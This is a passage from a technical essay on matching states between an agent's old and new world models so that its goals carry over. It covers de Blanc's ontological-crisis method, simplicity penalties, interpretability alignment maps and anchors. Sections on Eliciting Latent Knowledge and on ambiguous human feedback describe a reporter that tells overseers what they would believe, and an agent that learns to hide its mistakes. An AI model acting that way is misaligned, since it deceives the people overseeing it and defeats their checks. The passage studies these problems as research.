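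The paper prints $\theta A_0 \varphi$ where the formula above has $A_0\varphi$. The printed version can't be right, because $A_0\varphi$ has a row for each sensor symbol and $\theta$ acts on states. The version above matches the paper's prose.

The utility function doesn't appear in this sum, so the search finds $\varphi$ from the transitions and readings alone. The agent carries its old utilities across only afterward. If two rewards agree under a map found this way, the map wasn't chosen to make them agree, so the method isn't circular.

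A reader in the discussion thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* complained that the paper never motivates the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetric. The complaint is fair, and the asymmetry matters because a map gets an infinite penalty if it rules out a reading that occurs, but only a finite one if it predicts some readings that never occur.

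### The corridor, with and without labels

De Blanc ran a simple hill-climbing search from random starting points. It found several local optima, and the best of 10 runs gave this $\varphi$, with the squares numbered from the left:

| New square | Old square it maps to |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (probability 0.496) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The end squares map to the end squares, and only the middle of the five new squares splits. The old utility was 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, so the utility carried over to the new model is 1 on the rightmost square and 0 on the others. Little information is lost, since translating an old state into the new model and back recovers the two end squares with certainty and the two inner ones with a probability of about 0.85.

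For the published pair of maps, the sum to be minimised is about 6.9, nearly all of it from the transitions. A map that spread every square evenly over the whole other corridor would give about 36. The method therefore penalises the kind of blurring that allowed a freely chosen coupling to make any two non-constant rewards agree.

We can see what each kind of label contributes by removing it. If the agent has no sensors but the actions keep their names, the mirror image of de Blanc's map is still excluded, because it reverses the moves. From the middle square, "left" takes the agent to the second square, but the mirrored map gives this move a probability of 0 (to three decimal places).

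Without the sensor terms, however, the goal is less certain. The two functions that tied in the last section, one merging the two rightmost squares and the other the two leftmost, each have an error of about 5.0 with the best choice of $\theta$. This is lower than the published map's 6.9, so the same method would choose either function over that map. With the sensor terms, both functions have infinite error. For example, the one that merges the two rightmost squares predicts a reading of "right end" on the fourth square, where the agent reads "neither".

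If we also allow the names "left" and "right" to be swapped, each map has exactly the same error as its mirror image, in which the goal moves to the left end.

| Labels that keep their meaning | Mirror image | Where the goal ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and sensors | Excluded | Last square on the right |
| Sensors only | Excluded | Last square on the right |
| Actions only | Excluded | Last square or last two squares on the right |
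| Neither | Fits equally well | Right end or left end |

The sensor rules out the mirror image because it distinguishes left from right. A sensor that reported only "end" or "not an end" would still rule out the merging functions, but ruling out the mirror image would again depend on the action names.

De Blanc required the map to be an isomorphism if the two models are isomorphic. If the model has nontrivial automorphisms, there are several isomorphisms to choose from. When the models share observations, these automorphisms must also preserve the sensor readings.

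### A coloured ring

Suppose positions 0, 2 and 4 of both six-state rings are red, the others are blue, and the agent has a sensor that reports the colour. If we ignore the dynamics and require only that matched states have the same colour, 3! × 3! = 36 of the 720 bijections remain. These include the swap of positions 1 and 3, since both are blue. Of the 36, 4 make A and B identical, or one in nine, compared with one in thirty of all 720. The colour requirement makes false matches more common among the candidates because both rewards happen to put their 3 on a red state and their 1 on a blue one.

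Adding the dynamics removes all four. Of the 12 maps that preserve the dynamics, 6 also preserve the colours. These are the rotations by an even number of steps and the reflections that keep red on red. Two of the six give a correlation of 0.864 between A and the carried B, two give −0.227 and two give −0.364. Requiring the colours to match halves the number of candidates but leaves the best correlation at 0.864.

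How much a sensor helps depends on the pattern of readings, not just the number of different readings. If positions 0, 1 and 2 are red and the rest are blue, only two maps remain, although the sensor still reports just two colours.

With alternating colours, more experience doesn't help either. From any state, taking a step changes the colour and staying put does not, so a model with only two states, "red" and "blue", predicts every reading correctly. The agent cannot work out from any sequence of actions and readings which of the three red states it started in, although reward A is 3 in one of them and 0 in the other two.

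### When looking alike isn't enough

Let $o_1$ and $o_2$ give the sensor reading in each state of the two models, and suppose $\varphi$ preserves readings, so that $o_2(\varphi(s)) = o_1(s)$. If reward B depends only on the reading, we can write it as $B = g \circ o_2$ for some function $g$, and then

$$B \circ \varphi = g \circ o_2 \circ \varphi = g \circ o_1$$

If states with the same readings always have the same reward, every correspondence that preserves readings carries the same reward across, so the analyst's choice among them doesn't matter. But when two states have the same readings and different rewards, the readings don't determine which one should correspond to the valuable state on the other side.

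One could avoid the problem by defining all goals in terms of readings. De Blanc mentions AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises the signal on a reward channel, but rejects this approach because people who build agents care about what happens in the world, and a signal is only a proxy that the agent might learn to manipulate.

The same gap appears when a person judges an agent from what a camera shows. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes exactly what such judgments leave open. Let $\Gamma$ be the matrix that turns a reward function into total returns for each sequence of states, and let $B$ (here a matrix, not the reward) average those returns over the sequences that the person thinks could have produced the observations. The person's feedback can't detect a change in returns that lies in

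$$\ker B \cap \operatorname{im}\Gamma$$

The changes left open are those that come from some reward function and average out to zero whatever the person sees. In one of the paper's examples, the reward functions left open include one that overvalues a state in which the agent has hidden its mistakes, and an agent trained on it would learn to hide them. In another example, nothing is left open because the person confuses only two sequences, so once the return of one is known, the average determines the return of the other.

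*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) adds that the remaining ambiguity depends on the person's beliefs, not on the true reward. An analyst could therefore determine this ambiguity before looking at any reward, just as one can count a model's automorphisms.

### The translator and the simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the best-known example of states that look alike but differ in value. An AI system controls a vault that contains a diamond. Its predictor takes a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show. Its reporter uses the predictor's internal values to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer.

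Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal values into human concepts. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they are inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the plan and the video to predict what a person who saw them would believe. Both answer every training question correctly. If the people ever make a mistake, the simulator does better in training because it copies the mistake.

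In the terms used here, these are two state correspondences. Suppose the person's model has just two states: "present", in which the camera shows a diamond, and "gone", in which it shows an empty pedestal. The predictor distinguishes three:

| State in the predictor | Camera shows | Translator's match | Simulator's match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | Diamond | Present | Present |
| Diamond stolen | Empty pedestal | Gone | Gone |
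| Diamond stolen, fake picture over the camera | Diamond | Gone | Present |

If "present" is worth 1 and "gone" is worth 0, the translator gives the reward (1, 0, 0) and the simulator gives (1, 0, 1). The two rewards have a correlation of 0.5 and an EPIC distance of 0.5. None of the training cases come from the third row, so they can't distinguish the two maps.

De Blanc's sensor term would favour the simulator, which is the wrong map. The simulator matches every state to one that looks the same, so its error on $D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\varphi)$ is zero. The translator matches the third state to "gone", which predicts an empty pedestal while the camera shows a diamond, so its error is infinite. If the person's model had a state for "gone, but still on camera", the translator could match the third state to that instead, and the two maps would tie. Transitions could count against the simulator only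 if the person's model correctly predicted what the thief's plan would do, and Christiano and colleagues are concerned with plans too complicated for people to follow.

Installing more cameras is sensible, according to "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", but may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan. The report also considers it unwise to depend on an ever-growing set of sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

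Christiano and colleagues then try better training data. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and supply the correct answers afterwards. A reporter could still pass by simulating a person who checks for every trick a human operator might think of. It would fail only on tricks beyond human understanding. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts the videos best. But that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, and then people would need the correspondence they were trying to train. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the right correspondence might be obvious once somebody found it, but they don't count this as a solution because they can't yet describe how anyone would recognise it.

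Other proposals penalise the simulator for how it works. The Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 report, invited proposals in 2022 and received 197. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main families, with a counterexample to each. One family rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's hidden state, because the simulator gives the same answer whenever the videos are the same. But a reporter could use the hidden state as a random seed to pick arbitrarily among the situations that fit the video, so its answers would vary without being true. Similarly, swapping positions 1 and 3 in the coloured ring keeps all six states distinct and all the colours right, but the match is still wrong.

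Another penalty in the 2021 report applies to reporters that wait for the predicted video. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that a theft will happen, whereas the simulator needs the prediction of what the camera will show. The counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera to keep showing the diamond, then steals it only if nobody can find out. In that case, what people will believe is determined before the thief decides whether to steal the diamond.

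### Later answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalized the worry as a theorem. Suppose the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. Suppose also that the training method has no preference among agents that would do equally well by its objective in every training situation. Then training may produce an agent that reports what the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator instead makes mistakes during training, in a way the agent can learn, every fully capable agent will report what the evaluator would believe.

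The theorem shows that perfect feedback can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. Because it already assumes that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, even a correspondence given in advance wouldn't remove the difficulty.

The theorem does not rule out methods that examine how the system reaches its answer. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* outlines one, in which we use cases without tampering to find the usual reason the diamond appears on camera, then check whether that reason still applies in a new case. This would compare states by how their readings are produced, so it could distinguish a real diamond from a picture of one. The center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* treats it as a real possibility that some pairs of mechanisms are too hard to tell apart in practice.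 Its later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, lists anomaly detection as optional.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead proposes training a language model under oversight of varying quality, telling it which quality applies, and specifying ideal oversight when the model is in use. This relies on the model generalising correctly to a level of oversight that was absent from training, which Friedl and colleagues show feedback alone can't guarantee.

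*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a more encouraging result about which hidden quantities two models must share. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different hidden variables. Once we know the value of either agent's variable, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, exactly when hers can also be worked out from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone.

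Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his hidden variable, since knowing either one leaves no further connection between them to explain. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so each observation must determine her variable by itself. Conversely, if each observation determines her variable, then that variable is information the observations share, and all such information has to pass through Bob's variable.

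Temperature is one of their examples. Separate portions of a gas in equilibrium all give nearly the same estimate of it, and once we know the temperature, the portions' detailed states are nearly independent. The theorems allow for these small errors. This helps de Blanc's agent that wants to keep a region at a certain temperature. Even if its new physics has no atoms, that physics should still have a quantity that plays the role of temperature, provided that the old theory predicted the separate portions correctly and the new one explains how they are connected.

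On the ring with alternating colours, the current colour passes the test. Given the agent's actions, any single reading reveals the starting colour, which determines every later reading. Position fails because no reading reveals it. The diamond also fails once a thief can fake what every camera shows. Observations can therefore preserve goals that depend on quantities like temperature when the model changes, but they don't guarantee this for a goal that depends on something they can't reveal.

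### When the sensors change

De Blanc assumed that both models use the same sensor symbols and left open how to handle replaced sensors or motors. If a new sensor reports 0 and 1 where the old one reported red and blue, someone has to decide which number means which colour. This decision is another correspondence, and an analyst who can choose it freely can readmit most of the maps that the sensor had ruled out. On the ring with alternating colours, rotating by one step takes each state to one of the other colour. If the analyst may swap the two codes, this rotation counts as preserving the readings, and all 12 of the original maps are admissible again.

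A sensor can also change while the symbols it outputs stay the same. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a weather station whose jammed wind gauge always reports "no wind". Matching states by their readings would pair a storm after the fault with a calm day before it. If a system knew about the fault and someone checked its answers against another station, it would do better to ignore the gauge and infer the wind from the other measurements. The picture over the vault's camera is the same kind of fault, except that the thief has a reason to conceal it.

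New sensors can reveal more than the old ones did. Friedl and colleagues mention Neptune, which astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. A reading from a new sensor can split a state that the old model treated as one. The old model made no prediction about that reading, so it can't help match the two models directly. If $\varphi$ is a function, both new states inherit the old state's reward, even if the people who chose that reward would have valued them differently had they been able to tell them apart.

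## Does a preference for simple correspondences help?

Several correspondences can fit the dynamics and observations, and an obvious way to choose is to take the simplest. This might also rule out circular correspondences, if one fitted to the rewards takes longer to describe than one chosen without using them.

### Length plus mismatch

The usual measure of simplicity is the length of a description in bits. Picking one item from a list of $N$ takes $\log_2 N$ bits if every item's name is equally long. The proposal is to choose the correspondence $\varphi$ that minimises

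$$L(\varphi) + \beta\, D(A, B \circ \varphi)$$

where $L(\varphi)$ is the length of its description and $D$ is the mismatch it leaves, for which we can use the EPIC distance. The number $\beta$ is an exchange rate, the number of bits that one unit of mismatch is worth. If $\beta$ is huge, only the fit counts and we are back to a free choice. If $\beta$ is zero, the shortest correspondence wins however badly it fits.

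On the six-state ring, the analyst can name one of the 12 maps that preserve the dynamics or one of all 720 bijections:

| Correspondence | Length of the list | Bits | EPIC distance from A to the carried B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best map that preserves the dynamics | 12 | 3.6 | 0.26 |
| Bijection that makes A and B identical | 720 | 9.5 | 0 |

The circular match takes 5.9 more bits and removes a distance of 0.26, so the analyst chooses it whenever $\beta$ is above about 23. Below that, the analyst keeps a rotation or a reflection and correctly reports that A and B differ.

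A preference for simplicity can't single out one of the 12 maps. "Leave every position where it is" sounds simpler than "rotate by two steps" only because of how the second ring happened to be numbered in the original table. A description that uses only the moves, not the numbers, fits all 12 maps equally well, so the 3.6 bits needed to specify one of them must come from something other than simplicity.

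### Room for the whole answer

A penalty of 9.5 bits may not be enough to discourage choosing a correspondence just to make the rewards agree, given how short the description of the reward itself is. B has one 3, one 1 and four 0s, which can be arranged on the ring in 6 × 5 = 30 ways. Specifying which of the 30 is B takes 4.9 bits, and the same is true for A.

Of the 9.5 bits in a free bijection, 4.9 therefore determine where B's 3 and 1 end up. The other 4.6 choose among the 24 ways of matching 0s with 0s, which don't affect the carried reward. The bijection can encode the whole arrangement of A's values, because if any of the 30 arrangements replaced B, some bijection would still turn it into A. B supplies only the list of values, and the correspondence determines all their positions.

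The same holds for any finite model, not just the ring. The number of bijections divided by the number that give the same carried reward is exactly the number of arrangements of the reward values, so a freely chosen bijection can produce any of them.

It makes more sense, then, to ask whether the correspondence is shorter than the reward it reproduces. If describing $\varphi$ takes fewer bits than describing A from scratch, B must have supplied some of the information. We can turn the saving into a probability. Use a code in which no description is the beginning of another, so that at most $2^{\ell}$ correspondences have descriptions of $\ell$ bits or fewer. Each of them carries B onto one reward. If A was equally likely to be any of $N$ arrangements, the chance that one of these short correspondences reproduces it is at most

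$$\frac{2^{\ell}}{N}$$

Reducing $\ell$ by one bit halves this limit. For a free bijection on the ring, $2^{\ell}$ is 720 and $N$ is 30, so the limit is above 1 and rules out nothing.

Even a short correspondence may not save much. Suppose B had put its 1 next to its 3, as A does. One of the 12 dynamics-preserving maps would then have made the rewards identical, and naming that map takes 3.6 bits, compared with 4.9 to specify the arrangement directly. But those 12 maps carry such a B onto 12 of the 30 arrangements, so a randomly arranged A would have had a 40% chance of matching. On the walled 10 × 10 grid, where 8 maps preserve the dynamics if actions may be rematched, the strength of the evidence depends on the goal. A reward with a different value in each of the 100 squares takes about 525 bits to arrange, and naming one of the 8 maps takes only 3, so a match would be extremely unlikely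 to happen by chance. If the goal is to reach one particular square, there are only 100 possibilities and a match could happen by chance up to 8% of the time, so a goal this simple can't provide much evidence of agreement.

### Short in which language?

All these lengths depend on the language used to describe the bijections. The table above gives equally long names to all 720 bijections, so the swap of positions 1 and 3 has a long description. Another analyst might describe a bijection by starting from the original numbering and stating which two positions to exchange. There are 15 such exchanges, so the same swap now takes 3.9 bits, only slightly more than a rotation. (Each language also needs a bit or so to indicate which kind of map follows, but this adds equally to both sides.) The circular match then wins at any exchange rate above about 1.2.

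Renumbering the positions can make the problem worse. If we swap the numbers of positions 1 and 3 in the second ring, the circular match becomes "match equal numbers", which is as short as a rule can be, even though the ring and the rewards are unchanged.

A standard theorem limits how much the choice of programming language can affect description length. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the same object differ by at most the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This bound is a constant that doesn't depend on the object. But naming any bijection on the ring takes under 10 bits, and a realistic translator is far longer, so the constant can exceed every difference we care about.

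The theorem is more useful in large models. In any language, only a tiny fraction of the bijections between two 100-square grids can have descriptions much shorter than 525 bits, because there are too few short descriptions. An analyst can still build a language with a one-word name for a particular circular match. But the translator must then contain that match in full, and a critic who asks for the word's definition will see how long it is.

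The bound of $2^{\ell}/N$ holds in any language the analyst chooses before seeing the rewards. A badly chosen language may give the right correspondence a long description, so that the analyst misses a real agreement, but it doesn't make chance agreements more common than the bound allows. An analyst who chooses the language after seeing the rewards can give any correspondence a short description, and so is again free to pick whichever correspondence makes the rewards agree. Lewis took his vocabulary from physics for this reason, and an analyst might reasonably use the variable names that the two models' builders had already written down.

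A correspondence with a short description can still be wrong. In the diamond example, suppose the predictor has one variable for whether the diamond is in the vault and another for what the camera shows. The translator matches states by the diamond variable and the simulator matches them by the camera variable. Each rule names one variable, so neither is shorter.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to infer one agent's preferences from its behaviour when the agent may not be rational. For example, an agent that always takes the best action according to a reward $R$ behaves exactly like one that always takes the worst action according to $-R$. These two explanations attribute opposite preferences to the agent, but their lengths differ by only a couple of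 minus signs.

### The missing exchange rate

The choice of $\beta$ is also unresolved. On the ring, $\beta$ determines whether A and B count as the same or different, but the definition of the EPIC distance doesn't specify how many bits a unit of distance should count for. If we measure mismatch by one minus the correlation instead, the threshold value of $\beta$ on the ring moves from 23 to 43.

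When the mismatch concerns dynamics or sensor readings, there is a principled way to weigh it against the length of the correspondence's description. Recording an event to which a model assigns probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. The Kullback-Leibler divergence that de Blanc used, divided by $\ln 2$ because he used natural logarithms, is the average number of extra bits per observation needed to record events with the wrong model. Multiplying this by the number of observations gives a total mismatch in bits, the same unit as description length. A correspondence with a longer description is preferable once it saves more bits on the observations than it adds to the description.

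Rewards don't come with such a rule. To convert a reward mismatch into bits, we would need a probability distribution over the rewards that two agents with the *same* goal might have. For example, if we knew that engineers who intend the same thing write down values that differ by about 5%, we could calculate how surprising a given mismatch is. Someone comparing two unfamiliar goals rarely knows this distribution, and adjusting $\beta$ until the result looks right gives the analyst one more way to choose the answer.

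### What happens when maps can be as complicated as we like

The experiments closest to this question match neural networks to algorithms, not rewards to rewards. They are still informative because researchers can vary how complicated the map is allowed to be while keeping everything else fixed, and can include networks that can't be running the algorithm.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies causal abstraction, the account of implementation that Geiger and colleagues defend. An *alignment map* is an invertible function that recodes the activations in each layer of a network. The analyst reserves some of the recoded coordinates for each variable of the algorithm. To test the map, the analyst runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, copies the coordinates reserved for one variable from the source run into the base run, undoes the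 recoding, and lets the network finish its calculation. The analyst then compares the network's answer with the one the algorithm gives when that variable takes its source value and everything else stays as it was. *Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps, on held-out test data, in which the two answers match.

Their Theorem 1 proves that a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm under five assumptions:

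1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that produces it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network already solves the task.

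The proof resembles the construction of a circular bijection. Because the activations retain everything about the input, the map can treat each case separately. Only countably many activations occur, while uncountably many would produce any given output, so the map can always send a swapped state to an unused activation that produces the required output. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem covers only swaps whose values come from actual inputs, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone could find the map from limited data.

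The experiments looked for such maps by training them. One experiment used the two-pair comparison task that Geiger and colleagues discuss and a network with three layers of 16 neurons. On the trained network, linear maps did well in the early layers and much worse in the third, which would normally suggest where the network stores the intermediate results. Non-linear maps did nearly perfectly in every layer, so they showed no such difference between layers.

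The team then tried an untrained network with random weights. With the most complicated maps, the best of five runs scored over 80% on a task where guessing scores about 50%. The fifth assumption fails for a random network, so the theorem does not guarantee this result.

For a more realistic test, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The task is to supply the recipient's name at the end of a sentence that mentions two people and then describes one giving something to the other. The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. Non-linear maps scored 100% on randomly initialised models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest sizes do not learn the task even when fully trained.

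The fit came almost entirely from the map rather than the network, which shows that a good fit under an unrestricted map is little evidence about the network.

### What restricted maps got right

The same experiments also provide the best evidence for preferring simple maps. On the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect before any training. Maps with one or two layers fell in between, and reached perfect accuracy as the model trained. Allowing only linear maps would therefore have let an analyst tell the trained model from the random one, which they could not have done if any map were allowed.

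In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained two networks to compute the same logical function of three comparisons, each with a different algorithm, so the right algorithm for each network was known. The two algorithms calculate different intermediate results, just as $xy + yz$ and $y(x + z)$ reach the same value by different steps. With linear maps, the right algorithm fitted perfectly in the second layer, while the wrong one scored about 75% on one network and 65% on the other. With non-linear maps, both algorithms fitted both networks almost equally well.

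A preference for simplicity should produce this result, but the test favoured simple correspondences. The researchers had trained each network to hold the intermediate results in particular neurons, without any recoding, so the correct correspondence was simple by design. If a network stored the same results in a more complicated form, linear maps might miss the algorithm it was using, and there is growing evidence that networks encode some quantities non-linearly.

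Sutter and colleagues therefore describe a dilemma in which restricting the maps assumes an answer to how networks store information, but lifting the restriction makes the result uninformative. They see no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. They suspect that the linear results are the meaningful ones, but say they can't justify this formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may be solving part of the problem itself.

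They propose paying more attention to generalisation. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but reused the same names. When the test names were also new, the team could no longer align the random 410-million-parameter model, even with complicated maps. The trained model still aligned perfectly with a non-linear map and reasonably well with a linear one. In this case, testing the map on new names separated the two models without any limit on the map's complexity.

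### Linear maps can cheat too

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found spurious matches among linear maps as well. Such a match needs two directions in the space of a network's activations. The activations separate along one direction according to some property of the input, and moving them along the other changes the output. The map can connect the two directions even if the network does not.

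To see how, write $h_b$ and $h_s$ for the activations on the base and source inputs. If an invertible linear map reserves one coordinate for the algorithm's variable, a swap changes the base activation to

$$h_b + \langle r,\, h_s - h_b \rangle\, w$$

The map measures the difference between the two inputs along the direction $r$, then moves the base activation along the direction $w$. In a general linear map, $r$ and $w$ can be quite different, so the analyst can measure one property and change another. The paper proves that such a map exists if the two directions exist and the two groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the scatter within each group. In a rotation, $r$ and $w$ must be the same direction. The analyst can still measure one property and change another by using a direction between those of the two properties, but the conditions are stricter.

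Both main experiments used a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone.

**Gender and verb number.** The first task used a rule that no speaker of English follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman … are"). All the subjects were singular. The team trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others. On Pythia-1B, swapping the supposed gender variable strongly affected the verb, an effect that must be spurious because English has no such rule.

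The paper measures the effect as the change in the log-odds of the target verb form against the original one. In another model, Qwen2-1.5B, the effect at the best layer was 2.83 with the adjusted maps, which multiplies the odds by about 17, and 2.03 with rotations alone. In GPT-2 Medium, the effect was about the same with rotations (2.53) as with the adjusted maps (2.46), which suggests that rotations can find false features too. For comparison, the effect for the real rule that singular subjects take singular verbs was 4.3 in Pythia-1B.

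The second task is more worrying because it was plausible. Llama 3.1 8B answers over 99% of two-digit additions correctly, and a published benchmark had suggested that it might use a variable for whether to carry a one. If it does, copying the variable's value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64, which has one, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations couldn't find the variable, but the slightly more flexible maps, trained on 34,400 pairs and tested on 1,000, found something that behaved just like it.

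*Parasite Features* gives three reasons to think it was an illusion. In the two adjusted coordinates, the direction that separated carrying from not carrying was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer, whereas for real number agreement the two could line up. Deleting both coordinates lowered the model's arithmetic accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. That drop was slightly larger than chance would explain, since deleting random pairs of coordinates left accuracy at 99.12%, give or take 0.13, and networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The most convincing reason is that the same method could connect the carry to any change from 1 to 9 with at least 96.6% accuracy, so its success in connecting the carry to a change of ten tells us little.

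A stricter preference for simplicity would have rejected this match, since rotations failed to produce it. But the model might still have a carry variable that it stores non-linearly. In that case, the simplest maps would miss the variable and the next simplest would produce a false match.

Testing on new examples didn't reveal the spurious maps either. In a third task, the team built a map linking a sentence's topic to its sentiment, so that changing a food word to an entertainment word would change whether the model classified the sentence as positive. The map still multiplied the odds of the target classification by about 37 when tested on nouns and adjectives that had never appeared in training. Testing on unfamiliar names had revealed the overfitted maps on random networks because those maps depended on particular names. But a map that connects two real, unrelated properties also works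 on new examples, because those examples have both properties.

### The same trick with rewards

A correspondence between states can match unrelated properties in the same way. Suppose two models of a house each have ten yes/no variables, giving 1,024 states, and one agent wants the light on while the other wants the door open. The two goals agree perfectly under the correspondence that swaps "light" with "door" and leaves the other eight variables alone. Specifying this swap takes about 5.5 bits, since there are 45 pairs of variables to choose from, while specifying an arbitrary bijection between the two sets of states would take almost 8,800 bits.

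The earlier bound would make this agreement look like overwhelming evidence, but only because it treats every set of 512 good states as equally likely. Specifying one such set out of 1,024 states takes about 1,019 bits, so the correspondence appears to save more than 1,000. But people don't choose goals by assigning rewards to states at random. If a goal is usually that one variable should be on or off, there are only 20 candidates, and specifying one takes 4.3 bits. Describing the exchange takes more bits than that, so the apparent evidence disappears.

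Requiring the correspondence to preserve the dynamics may not help. If each variable has its own switch that flips it, and the analyst may also choose which actions correspond, exchanging the light with the door preserves every transition. It also makes the rewards agree in all 1,024 states, including any the analyst set aside for testing. Yet one agent will sit in a lit room with the door shut, while the other will open the door and leave the light off.

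## What do independently known matches add?

An engineer could quickly find that a correspondence swaps light and door by running both models of the house, turning on the light and noting which variable changes in each. If the light variable changes in both, a correspondence that matches light with door cannot be right. This test relies on *anchors*, pairs of states known to match on independent grounds. Here the two models' states before the light goes on form one anchor, and their states afterward form another.

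### What makes an anchor independent

An anchor is independent of the rewards if the evidence for it would have been the same whatever the rewards were. The engineer's anchors meet this condition, because the same variables would have changed if both agents had wanted the light off. An anchor is independent of structure if it can distinguish between two maps that fit the structure equally well. A pair found by comparing dynamics can't do that, since the mirror image of the pair would fit just as well.

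Paired recordings are the most direct source of independently known matches. When two models run on the same events, their states at the same moment form an anchor. A picture and its caption also form this kind of anchor if someone wrote the caption while looking at the picture.

People can also label the states in each model separately, and the analyst can then pair states that have the same label. Whether these pairs are independent of the rewards depends on the labels. "Kitchen" and "charging pad" describe places, but "goal", "success" and "danger" describe how good or bad a state is, so pairing two states labelled "goal" uses the rewards.

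When one model replaces another, physical continuity can identify a pair of matching states. If a technician installs new software while a robot stands on its charging pad, the old model's last state matches the new model's first state because the robot hasn't moved. Similarly, if an old sensor outputs "red" for a tile and its replacement outputs "1" for the same tile, the technician knows that those two codes match.

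In each case, both states are causally linked to the same thing, much as a name is linked to its bearer according to causal theories of reference.

### Does a discovery bring its own map?

De Blanc's agent has to search for the map between its old and new models. One reply is that a real agent seldom needs to search, because the evidence that makes it adopt a new model usually shows how the new states relate to the old ones. The reply's example is special relativity, which replaced velocities of any size with velocities below the speed of light, $c$, and also gave rules for combining velocities and for calculating how acceleration changes them.

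This is right about most scientific discoveries, but the example is less helpful to the reply than it looks. In the old physics, velocities $u$ and $v$ in the same direction combine to $u+v$. In relativity they combine to

$$\frac{u+v}{1+uv/c^2}$$

Suppose an agent with the old physics wanted to travel at 1.5 times the speed of light. Which new velocity should inherit that reward? Relativity supplies at least three reasonable ways to match a new velocity $v$ with an old one:

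| What the match keeps | Old velocity matched with $v$ | New velocity that inherits the old $1.5c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Speed measured by people on the ground | $v$ | None |
| The rule that velocities add | $c\,\text{artanh}(v/c)$ | $0.905c$ |
| Ground distance covered per hour of the traveller's own time | $v/\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$ | $0.832c$ |

The second match preserves the dynamics exactly, so a search based on how velocities combine would select it. The third would be more useful to an agent that wanted to reach a distant star before growing old. The theory contains all three formulas, and nothing in it determines which one the old word "velocity" should now refer to.

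The choice among the three matches hardly matters at everyday speeds, since they differ by less than one part in a million even at a thousandth of the speed of light. The reply therefore holds where the old theory worked well, because every measurement that both theories describe correctly can serve as an anchor. But it fails at speeds where the old theory was wrong, and a goal may depend on those speeds.

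### How many anchors are enough?

Any two bijections that preserve the dynamics and respect every anchor still differ by an automorphism of the second model, but that automorphism must fix every anchored state in that model. So if any such bijections exist, there are exactly as many as there are automorphisms that fix all the anchored states. The anchors determine the bijection when the only such automorphism is the identity.

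On the six-state ring, 12 maps preserve the dynamics if maps may swap clockwise and anticlockwise. An anchor for position 0 leaves two of them, a rotation and a reflection. Adding an anchor for position 3 rules out neither, because the reflection that keeps position 0 in place also keeps the opposite position in place. Adding an anchor for any of the other four positions instead leaves one map.

| Model | Maps that preserve the dynamics | Left after one anchor | Anchors needed |
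|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, actions matched by name | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Ring, actions rematched | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Walled 10 × 10 grid, actions rematched | 8 | 1 (2 if the square is on a diagonal) | 1 |
| Six states, every action leads to a random state | 720 | 120 | 5 |
| House with ten switches, actions rematched | About 3.7 billion | About 3.6 million | 5 |

The last column assumes well-chosen anchors. With uninformative dynamics, each anchor fixes only its own state's match, so six states need five anchors (the sixth match follows by elimination). The house also needs only five, although it has 1,024 states. Its maps can reorder the ten variables and swap on and off for any of them. Once the order is known, the first anchor shows which variables are swapped. Four more anchors can identify the order by giving each variable its own pattern of changes, since four yes/no observations distinguish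 up to 16 variables.

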